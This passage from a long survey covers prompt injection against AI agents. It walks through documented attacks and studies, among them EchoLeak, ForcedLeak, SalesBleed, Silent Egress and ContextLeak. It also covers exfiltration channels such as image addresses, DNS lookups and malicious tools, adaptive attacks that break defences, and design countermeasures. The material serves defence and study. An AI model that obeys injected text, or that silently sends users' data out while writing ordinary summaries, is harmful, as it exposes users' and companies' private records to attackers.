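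Brodt and colleagues note that an injection may not need a jailbreak if it asks for something the model would normally do. Support agents routinely refund orders, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may not refuse an injected request for a refund.

Attackers can sometimes exploit a user's permissions without manipulating the model. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could hijack Anthropic's Claude for Chrome (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the product didn't check that the click came from the user. Another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The victim had to have the malicious extension installed, which is harder to arrange than a visit to a web page. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude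 act without asking.

### A forged payment at a fictional travel agent

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) uses an invented example to show how reconnaissance helps an attacker write a convincing injection. Amit works for Akamai, and the article promotes Akamai's firewall for AI applications. The target is Varda, an AI travel agent that can search for flights, take payments, issue bookings and send email. The attacker wants a free ticket.

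Varda normally takes a payment before it issues a booking, so the attacker first needs three pieces of information:

- **The rule.** The attacker asks Varda about its procedures and notes how it words its refusals. The answers show that it won't confirm a booking without a successful payment on record.
- **The tool.** Varda's tool list shows that the booking tool needs an identifier for the flight offer and another for the payment.
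- **The data format.** The attacker makes one genuine booking and asks Varda to show what the payment tool returned.

The attacker then searches for a flight and gets the current offer's identifier and price. Offers expire, so the rest has to happen in the same session. The attacker types a message that imitates a payment result for the exact price, followed by Varda's supposed acknowledgement of it. When the attacker asks for the ticket, the model finds what looks like a payment earlier in the conversation, treats the rule as satisfied and calls the booking tool. The booking service receives a valid offer and a payment identifier in the right format, so it issues the ticket.

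A model could plausibly mistake typed text for a tool's output, since Ye and colleagues found that wording had more effect than role tags on who a model took to be speaking. But Amit doesn't name a model or give a success rate, and the example doesn't show that the trick would work on any particular product. A current model might well notice that a payment result had arrived in a customer's message.

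A check in the booking service would stop the attack even if the model were completely fooled. Amit recommends that the service look up the payment identifier in the payments database before it issues a ticket. The invented identifier wouldn't be there, so the booking would fail. Because the attacker also has a real identifier from the genuine booking, the service should confirm that the payment was for this offer, at this price, and hasn't been used for another ticket. Ordinary online checkouts need the same checks, since customers can alter what their browsers send.

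Amit also recommends requiring human confirmation for high-value actions and using software that watches conversations for probing and forged tool results. Akamai sells such software. It might reveal the attacker earlier, but the database check is the better protection against this theft because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording.

### Why parameterized queries have no counterpart

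Amit compares the preparation for this attack with that for SQL injection, in which an intruder identifies the database and finds a field whose contents reach a query, then writes the malicious input. The comparison is fair for the attacker's side, but David C warns that it misleads defenders, because SQL injection has a complete fix and prompt injection doesn't.

The fix is the parameterized query. A program that looks up a customer's orders sends the database a command with a placeholder where the email address belongs:

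`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`

The program sends the address separately, and the database uses it only after the structure of the command is fixed. If a visitor enters SQL code instead of an address, the database searches for a customer whose email address is that string of code and finds none. This protection works for every possible input, so the programmer doesn't have to predict what attackers will try.

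A language model doesn't fix its instructions before it reads the data. Developers can mark a ticket as data, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for suspicious text. David C describes these methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. They make the model less likely to follow instructions in the ticket but don't rule it out.

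The difference also affects testing. Brodt and colleagues note that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, doesn't have deterministic outcomes. The same text can fail against a model once and succeed the next time, so the shop can learn very little from a single failed attack.

Even if an agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, a shop would still have to decide which requests a stranger may make of its support agent. A ticket asking to cancel an order is data from outside, but it is also a request that the shop wants the agent to handle.

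Parameterized queries also have a limit, because placeholders can stand for values but not field names. McKinsey's Lilli was vulnerable for that reason. Programmers usually solve this by accepting field names only from a fixed list, and some agent designs similarly limit which actions untrusted text can influence.

David C suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection. SQL injection is a discouraging precedent. First described in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases, and a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

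### Stealing data from a simulated bank

How often injection works depends on the model, the wording, the task and the number of attempts. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues tested injection in June 2025 in a simulated bank from AgentDojo. In this benchmark, agents use tools to carry out ordinary tasks, and some of the data they read contains injected instructions. The banking section has 16 user tasks and 11 tools.

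The researchers' injected message claimed to come from the user and asked the agent to email some of the user's personal details to an outside address before finishing its task. The agent had already come across these details while working. They tried four versions of the message on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4, and counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked any of the details. Most models leaked something in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 did so in 40%. The attacks also cut most agents' task completion rates by 15–50%.

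Compliance differed widely between the four messages, which the averages don't show. When the message asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 resisted every time. When it asked for other details but not the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training made the models cautious about passwords. If so, the training taught them to recognise especially sensitive data but did much less to make them question a request to send an account balance to a stranger's address.

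A little reconnaissance helped the attacker. The attack succeeded 12.7% of the time when the message used neutral terms for the user and the model, 16.8% when it named both correctly, and 11.1% when the names were wrong. In a larger set of 48 banking tasks, GPT-4o leaked data in about 15% of cases. The riskiest tasks involved looking up account information or changing security settings, perhaps because a request for personal data looks less out of place there.

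All six models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about a system built today. The pattern in the password results is more useful because it suggests testing an agent with requests for ordinary customer data as well as obvious secrets.

### Attacking ChatGPT through a web page

In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (May 2026), Yang, Na and Choi attacked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3, without knowing its system prompt or how it worked internally. They asked it to summarise a web page they had written and counted how often it followed the page's instructions instead.

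The researchers compared two ways of writing the page. An older technique, from 2022, tries to convince the model that it has finished the user's task and should start another. It worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). Their own technique makes the user's request and the start of the page look like a worked example, so that the model treats the attacker's task as the next item in the series. It worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%).

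These rates measure whether the model changed tasks, and most of the attempts involved no data theft. Yang and colleagues demonstrated theft separately on GPT-5.2, using an invented birthday stored in the chatbot's memory. Their server log from 3 February 2026 shows three requests within five seconds. ChatGPT fetched the first page, then a second page with text intended to weaken its safety training, and finally an address that contained the birthday. Yang and colleagues give no success rate for this full sequence.

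The 72% also depends on favourable conditions. The attacker had to predict that the user would ask for a summary. Every trial used nearly the same request, in Korean, and the researchers noticed that small changes in tone affected the result. The comparison between the two techniques is still informative, because a tester who had tried only the older one would have concluded that the model was almost immune.

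### What recent system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests of the new model, including an indirect injection test by the security company Gray Swan. The test draws on public competitions in which people tried to write injections that worked on leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. Gray Swan chose 1,804 of the attacks that transferred well from one model to another and ran them in 37 scenarios. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

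| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most other models were between 24% and 53%. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when the model operated a computer through its screen, where the rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, the category closest to the web shop's agent.

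Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against injection, but other safety classifiers were active and sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. This doesn't seem to have affected the result, because attacks succeeded about as rarely on Opus 4.8 (one of 1,653 runs) as on Fable 5.1 itself (four of 5,471). The comparison with other companies' models is less certain because Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested those models through public services, which may or may not have had extra protections.

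The main limitation of the 1.0% figure is that people wrote the attacks against other models. Anthropic says models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because participants tailored their attacks to them, so it reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the 1.0% doesn't measure how Fable 5.1 would do against someone who had practised on it.

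The scores also change with the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a success rate against Opus 5 of 2.0% after 15 attempts in an earlier version of the test, and reproduces a chart showing 2.8% for Fable 5. Both figures more than doubled in the September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios run with Anthropic's own software. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

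Anthropic's models have improved quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have since beaten it. The September figures are already for an older model, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card for its successor in November.

### Training and classifiers against attackers who adapt

Most defences look good when researchers test them with a fixed set of known attacks, but real attackers can see that an attempt has failed and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted in this way. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

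The researchers used several methods. In one, a language model wrote variations on an attack, a program scored how close each came to succeeding, and the best became the starting point for the next round. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model to write text that earns higher scores. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Type of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attacks |
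|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Repeating the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| Model training | MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
| Classifier | Detectors from Protect AI, Google and others | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden test | MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

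MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one, such as summarising the same material. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the material probably caused it. Attackers who knew the design wrote text that didn't trigger the call when the agent was asked to summarise it. Training failed because it covered known attacks, and the new ones often imitated system instructions in ways the models hadn't seen.

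Four months earlier, Alizadeh and colleagues had tested two of these defences, Protect AI's detector and repeating the user's request, and found that each reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o to zero in the 16 banking tasks. The adaptive attacks beat both defences more than 90% of the time. The tests used different tasks and models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but zero successes against known attacks didn't predict much about how the defences would perform against adaptive ones.

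The adaptive attackers had advantages that a stranger attacking the web shop might lack. In the classifier tests, the attacking program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also allowed large amounts of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how efficiently. An anonymous visitor sees only the chatbot's replies, and someone who sends a poisoned email may see nothing. But the human participants also had limited information, and they still beat every defence in a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

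Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. However, many successful injections looked like ordinary business notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block genuine messages. On Alizadeh and colleagues' set of 48 tasks, Protect AI's detector reduced successful attacks almost to zero, but the agent also completed substantially fewer tasks. A support desk using such a detector could ignore real customers whose wording resembles an injection.

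Developers have since improved both the models and the protections around them. Anthropic says many of its products scan tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks tool calls it judges dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both layers independently. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks. But judging a proposed action, such as sending an email to a particular address, may be easier than judging text, because the classifier can check whether the user's request gives any reason for it.

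Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts against Claude models in auto mode are encouraging evidence for this approach. Willison remains wary, and in his 2026 post "Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode" he remarked on how much faith Anthropic places in the setting. Newer models are probably much harder to attack than those from 2025, but the September benchmark used borrowed attacks, so it can't show that they resist adaptive ones. Yang and colleagues' jump from 3% to 72% is a reason to expect different results from borrowed and adaptive attacks.

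### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach is to limit what the model can do if it is fooled. David C recommends deterministic safeguards of this kind over trying to keep every malicious message away from the model.

A plan-then-execute agent decides on its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside text. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's tickets, the plan might be to fetch the tickets, summarise them and display the result. A ticket that asks for customer records can't add a database search, because the program runs only the planned steps. The ticket can still distort the summary, and if the plan includes sending a reply, it may also influence what the reply contains.

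Brodt and colleagues describe a delayed attack that gets around this design. The injected text makes the agent include in its output an instruction to take some action when the user next writes certain words, such as "thanks". The plan for the current request doesn't change, but when the user later writes those words, the agent makes a new plan with the attacker's instruction already in the conversation. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping output based on untrusted text out of the input for later plans.

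The design also makes some useful tasks impossible. An employee can't ask the agent to read an email and do whatever it requests, because the agent would have to choose its actions after reading the email. In a smaller version of this design, the model selects the tools it needs for the task and can use no others. This reduced successful attacks in Alizadeh and colleagues' 16 banking tasks to 3.1%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks.

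**Separate models.** One model plans and can call tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. The shop's second model might read a ticket and extract an order number, which ordinary code stores under a label. The first model can then use the label to request an order lookup without seeing the number. The code must keep the second model's free text from reaching the first, because an injection could pass along with it.

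An attacker can still control the stored value. A ticket might make the second model extract someone else's order number or give the attacker's email address as the customer's. The first model would then carry out a sensible plan with the wrong data.

**CaMeL**, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, addresses that remaining gap. David C calls the 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program. Special software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks those records against the operator's rules. For example, the shop could have a rule that customer records may go only to the address in that customer's account. If the address came from a ticket, the check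 would block the email, even if both models had been fooled.

CaMeL comes closer to a parameterized query than the other defences do, because its rules apply whatever the attacker writes. But it is only as good as those rules, which someone has to write for every tool. Too many rules would interrupt employees with approval requests, which they might start to grant without reading. CaMeL also doesn't stop injected text from making a summary misleading, since that involves no forbidden tool call.

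In its designers' own tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, a moderate drop from the 84% completed by an unprotected agent. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke used an architecture like CaMeL's, so their results are not evidence against it. They also don't show that an implementation would withstand determined attackers, who might look for mistakes in the rules or in the software that applies them. In June 2025, Alizadeh and colleagues noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated CaMeL against their data-theft attacks.

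All three designs rely on the user being honest and treat outside text as untrusted. They suit the shop's staff agent, which works for employees and reads strangers' tickets. They do little for the public chatbot, where the attacker writes the request on which the plan is based. The chatbot's protection has to come from permission checks and limits in the tools' own code.

David C also advises logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection. If a shop's public chatbot suddenly makes five refund calls that the refund tool rejects, the shop has a clear warning and can end the session before the visitor finds a request that works.

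## How data leaves the agent

An injected instruction can make the web shop's agent look up a customer's record, but the record still has to reach the attacker. An attacker using the public chatbot can read its replies, so the reply is the exfiltration channel. If the attacker hides the instruction in a support ticket instead, the agent shows its answer to an employee, and the attacker needs another way to get the record out of the organisation.

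Against the first attacker, the shop has to rely on limiting what its tools return to strangers. The second attacker can use several paths, and each needs its own control.

| Path | How the data travel | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Images and link previews | Software loads a web address that contains the data | Load nothing automatically, or only from approved domains |
| Name lookups | The data form part of a domain name that a computer looks up | Remove unapproved addresses before anything processes them |
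| Outgoing tool calls | The agent sends an email or web request | Restrict recipients and destinations in code |
| A malicious tool | The model passes the data to the tool as arguments | Decide which tools the agent may have |
| Unsafe display | A script in the model's answer runs in the reader's browser | Treat the answer as text, never as code |

### Images, links and name lookups

When a chat window displays an answer that includes an image, the browser requests the image from the address in the answer. An attacker can inject text that instructs the model to include an image whose address is on the attacker's server and ends with private data. The server receives the data with the request, even if it has no image to send back. According to Zenity (2025), a company that sells security for AI agents, Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against a Bing agent in June 2023. A link can carry data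 in the same way, but someone has to click it unless the program that displays it fetches a preview.

Website operators limit image loading with a content security policy, a list of approved sources that the site sends to the browser. The browser refuses images from anywhere else, even if the model's output includes them. But the policy only checks where a request goes, not what data the address contains or who currently owns an approved domain.

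Data can also leave through Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which are harder to notice than web requests. Before a computer contacts a server by name, it uses DNS to find the server's numerical address. A lookup for a name that nobody has requested before normally reaches a name server that the domain's owner controls. If an attacker owns the domain and the name contains a customer's email address, the attacker can read the email address from the lookup, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Inspecting only web requests doesn't detect this, so it's safer to remove the email address from the agent's answer before any browser or other program processes it.

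### EchoLeak and attacks without a click

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, the instructions made it put sensitive material into an image address. Microsoft's content security policy should have blocked the image, but Zenity explains that the address used a trusted Microsoft domain, so the employee's software sent a request containing the sensitive material.

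Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the underlying problem an "LLM Scope Violation". An outsider's email had led the model to use data that the outsider had no right to see. Ravia's team at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by the time of disclosure in June, as Willison noted in a piece of the same title. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and said that no customers were affected.

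"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The victim still has to use the assistant in a way that makes it read the attacker's text, which most employees with an assistant will do sooner or later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports the researchers' claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability. Zenity points to its own demonstration against Copilot at Black Hat 2024, so the claim depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Willison considered EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already found in a dozen products.

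### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Two attacks on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, started with a Web-to-Lead form. Companies put these enquiry forms on their websites, and Salesforce saves each submission in the company's customer database as a lead, or possible sale. Anyone can submit a form.

Noma Security reported the first attack, ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News, a security news site, gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. The attack's instructions were in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent about the lead, the instructions made it put other leads' details into an image address, and the request for that image sent the details to the researchers' server.

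Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked that request, but Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that it still approved a domain Salesforce had let expire. The researchers registered the domain, for about five dollars according to The Hacker News, and received the lead data in their server logs. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says a real attack would probably have gone unnoticed because the data would have gone to a domain that Salesforce trusted.

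Salesforce took back the domain, corrected its policy and added Trusted URLs, an allowlist that stops agents from producing links to unapproved addresses. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* dates the allowlist to 8 September 2025, six weeks after Noma's report. Salesforce described the allowlist as a safeguard for use "after a successful prompt injection", so it was not claiming to have stopped the injection itself.

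### SalesBleed and what the repair left open

In June 2026, Zenity Labs reported a second attack that started with the same form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how SalesBleed used DNS to get account data past the Trusted URLs check. The researchers took company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could access much more. The attacker needed no login, and the employee didn't have to click anything. Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August.

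*Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so it failed to recognise certain addresses it should have blocked. Agentforce could show the employee a message that the content was blocked even though the data had already left. That message doesn't prove that the block worked, so investigators should check DNS and network logs.

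Zenity Labs found two more problems in the agent's connection to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Slack fetches a preview when a link appears in a message, so if the agent posted a link with customer data in its address, the data leaked immediately. The agent could also reply in Slack discussions without asking the employee or making clear who had prompted the message. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages that appeared to come from a trusted company agent.

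The 2025 repair left most of the attack chain in place. Text from strangers still entered the model's input, and the agent could still search every record the employee was allowed to read. The protection depended on one filter that had to interpret every web address exactly as browsers and other programs would. Slack added a program that fetched addresses automatically, and the phishing messages didn't need a web address.

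Salesforce now requires confirmation for risky Slack actions by default. Zenity Labs had confirmed fixes for the whole attack chain by 21 September, but it warned, according to Poireault, that other agents have the same combination of untrusted records, automatically loaded content and access to sensitive data.

Antipov points out that the planted record stays in the database, so the instructions could take effect each time someone asks about the lead. A company that repairs its agent should also look for suspicious leads and delete them, as The Hacker News advised after ForcedLeak.

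### When a trusted service makes the request

Microsoft's repairs after EchoLeak left other ways for data to leave. In June 2026, Varonis Threat Labs disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that one click on a microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar data and files. The browser's policy trusted Bing, and the researchers found a way to make Bing request an address they chose. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one click data theft* reports that Microsoft patched the flaw and rated it 10 out of 10 for severity.

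*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more ways to get data out of Copilot without the user clicking anything, found by the team that discovered EchoLeak. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails. Copilot rejected a direct command but obeyed one worded as a routine business requirement, so Microsoft's defences against injection didn't prevent the attacks.

| Exit | How the data left | Patched in 2026 |
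|---|---|---|
| Image address | Another Microsoft service fetched it, outside the browser's policy | 15 November |
| Generated document | A background service opened a link in the saved file | 11 November |
| Code interpreter | Code bypassed the network restrictions and contacted an outside server | 17 September |

In the first case, Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* names Bing as the service that fetched the address, while TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions Teams. In the second case, the service was inspecting files saved to Microsoft's online storage, and the data left through that background check. The team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

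The third exit was through the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot runs generated code. Its limits on internet access depended partly on settings that code inside the sandbox could remove. According to TechRadar, the code could then connect directly to the internet. A firewall outside the sandbox would have applied regardless of those settings.

Cato knew of no affected customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cato complained Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Microsoft had restricted the browser, but Copilot had gained new features and used more services that could contact the internet. A policy that restricts only one of these services can't stop data from leaving through the others.

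### Silent Egress

Some agents have a tool that makes web requests, so injected text can use it to send data out directly. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with an agent that automatically fetched any web page the user mentioned and added its title, description and text to the model's input. The model was qwen2.5:7b, a small open model run locally.

The researchers put a fake secret in the model's input and always asked it to summarize a page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server they controlled. They varied whether the instruction was in the page's title, description, body or link text, whether the model reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

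The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%) and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the model sent the data through a tool call and then wrote an ordinary summary that gave no sign of the leak, so a company that reviewed only the agent's answers would miss it.

Splitting the secret into pieces made the attack less reliable. On average, the agent contacted the server in 99% of runs when the page asked for the whole secret and 77% when it asked for pieces. The share of runs whose first request contained recognisable secret data fell from 97% to 26%. Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting gets past filters that inspect one request at a time.

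That conclusion is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. The measure was supposed to count any fragment of the secret, so a low value may also mean the model sent the wrong text. The researchers also report a lower rate for the first three requests together (16%) than for the first alone, which is impossible under their definition. They don't report how often all four pieces arrived.

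They then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Model tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
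| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most convincing because the model tried to send the secret every time and ordinary code blocked every attempt. The address filter also blocked every attempt, but its list of forbidden words included "collect", which appears in the researchers' example attack addresses and which a real attacker would replace with another word.

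The results for the last two filters are hard to interpret because these filters act after the model has requested a tool call, so they shouldn't change how often it requests one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values while monitoring is active, but they don't explain how the model could detect the monitoring. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible.

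The 88% figure is weak evidence about current products because the researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, putting the secret directly into the input and giving the model minimal instructions. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the low attack rates in Gray Swan's tests of recent Claude models suggest the opposite. The allowlist result should apply better to current products because it doesn't depend on the model. It covers only web requests, though, because the researchers didn't test DNS.

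### ContextLeak

An attacker can also supply the tool that receives the data. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) studied malicious tools that attackers might publish in public directories. The attacker needs no account on the victim's system, but the victim has to install the tool. The agent must then choose it for a task and pass private information to it as arguments. The tool's code forwards whatever it receives to the attacker.

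Jia and colleagues focused on making the agent's model hand over the information. They trained a language model, using 800 simulated users, to write tool names and descriptions that made a tool seem necessary for every task and seem to need the user's full context. A description scored zero if the agent ignored the tool and between 1 and 2 if the agent chose it, depending on how closely the arguments matched the private text.

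They tested the results on 200 other simulated users. The table shows how often each model chose the malicious tool when the tool's description was designed to collect a particular kind of information. The researchers had tuned the attack on Qwen-3-8B and didn't adapt it to the other models.

| Model | User's request | Conversation history | List of installed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92% | 89% | 86% |
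| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

When a model chose the tool, it usually passed on most of the information. GPT-5.1's copies of conversation histories scored 0.91 out of 1 for word-by-word similarity to the originals.

The researchers also tried 100 attacks on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 tools available. In 22 of them, it chose the malicious tool and then passed on most of the private text. This is the best evidence that the attack works on a real product, but the test assumed that the user had already installed the malicious tool.

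Four programs that look for malicious text in tool descriptions missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools, while flagging no more than 2% of harmless ones. The malicious descriptions contained no obvious commands, only plausible reasons for needing information. One of the programs, Ant Group's MCPScan, can also analyse a tool's code, but the researchers' tools contained only harmless placeholder code. A real tool that sends data to an attacker would contain more for it to detect, although Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which malicious tools evaded code scanners too.

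Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, chose the malicious tool about as often as the ordinary Llama 3 model it was trained from. StruQ and SecAlign, also trained to resist injection, reduced the rate from between 34% and 67% to 10% or less.

Jia and colleagues attribute this improvement mainly to damage to the models' general ability to use tools, but their figures don't clearly support that. Without an attack, the original model chose the correct tool only 18% of the time, and StruQ and SecAlign scored 15% and 17%. The quality of the arguments they passed to tools fell more. Because the original model usually picked the wrong tool, it is a poor basis for judging how well the defences work or how much they harm tool use.

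An outbound allowlist may not help once someone has installed a malicious tool. If the tool runs on the attacker's server, the operator has to approve that server for the tool to work, and the tool call itself delivers the data. The agent's code could check the arguments first and reject, for instance, a whole conversation sent to a weather tool. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this defence but warn that it could make tools less useful, since many need some of the user's information. The web shop can avoid the problem in its support agent by choosing the tools itself, but employees who add tools to a coding assistant are more exposed.

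### Unsafe display of the model's answer

A web page can treat part of a model's answer as code instead of text. Quarkslab, a security company, found this while testing a customer's live system, then rebuilt the flaws in a fictional medical assistant called FailMed AI to protect the customer's identity. The reconstruction also used a different model because the original was no longer available. The attacker had an ordinary account, so the attack was authenticated.

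The testers first got the assistant to include an image in its answer, which could have carried a patient's information to an outside server. They then got it to write a script, which the page ran. At that point the script ran only in the attacker's own conversation, so it harmed no one else.

Two ordinary web flaws let an attacker use the platform as an administrator. Scripts could read the session cookie, the token a browser uses to show that someone has logged in. Each conversation also had a predictable address, and the server didn't check whether the person opening it owned the conversation. An attacker could therefore send the address to an administrator. When the administrator opened it, a script in the conversation ran in their browser and sent their cookie to the attacker.

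Quarkslab mainly recommends checking and encoding everything the model outputs, so that the browser displays any code as plain text. It also recommends a strict content security policy and an ownership check on conversations. The cookie should use the standard setting that hides it from scripts, although a script running in an administrator's page could still act on the administrator's behalf.

A visitor without an account might reach a similar flaw. If the web shop's staff review chatbot conversations in an internal console, an answer the visitor has manipulated will appear in an employee's browser. The console has to treat that answer as untrusted too, even though the shop's own chatbot wrote it.

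### Outbound allowlists

An allowlist enforced by code is the strongest control on outgoing requests because it works even after the model has obeyed an attacker. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", since attackers look for the remaining 1%. An allowlist can meet that standard for the requests it covers, but an operator can easily overlook some requests or approve the wrong destinations.

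ForcedLeak used an approved domain that anyone could buy, and EchoLeak and SearchLeak used approved Microsoft services. Lan and colleagues also warn about hijacked subdomains and approved sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. Operators should approve exact names, remove those the agent no longer needs, and check who owns the rest. They should be especially wary of services that fetch addresses on request, because approving one can let the agent reach any address on the internet.

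Filtering by domain name is also too coarse for some tools. The shop's agent needs to contact its email provider, but it can write to anyone through that provider. The email tool's code should therefore restrict the recipient, for example to the address on the customer's account. A public code repository poses the same problem, because the agent may need the site for its work, but strangers can read what it publishes there.

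The rules have to apply to every component that can send a request. For the shop, this includes the agent's server, the employee's browser, any sandbox, and the messaging service that displays the agent's answers. The server's short list of needed destinations is fairly easy to maintain. A general research assistant that browses the web can't work with a short list, so its operator has to depend more on limiting the private data the assistant can read.

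### Blocking automatic loading

A support agent seldom needs to show images from other websites, so the shop can block them in the agent's answers with little loss. This removes the path that ForcedLeak used. The shop should also turn off link previews for the agent's messages, because Slack's preview leaked data without the browser loading an image.

The check has to run before a browser or messaging service receives the answer. If the page has already started loading an address, removing the image and displaying a warning won't recover the data. The shop's code should also parse each address with a well-tested library and reject anything it can't interpret. SalesBleed got past the filter because it mishandled unusual addresses.

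Even when automatic loading is blocked, a person can still click a link. The shop could display only links to its own pages and have its code build those links from an order or product number. The model then has no chance to put a customer's details in an address.

### Narrowing what the agent can read

Limiting the data an agent can access reduces the damage whichever path the attacker uses, including the chatbot's own reply. If the shop's code returns only the orders of the customer who opened the ticket, an injected request for every customer's email address returns nothing. The query tool in SalesBleed had no such limit.

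This control makes assistants less useful, because some legitimate requests need broad access. An employee may want Copilot to search all their email, or may ask the shop's agent whether other customers have reported the same fault. The operator can allow those searches in sessions that contain no outside text and block them once a stranger's ticket enters the model's input. This follows the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Blocking searches doesn't protect data already in the conversation, so the agent should start a new session before it reads the ticket.

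### Human approval

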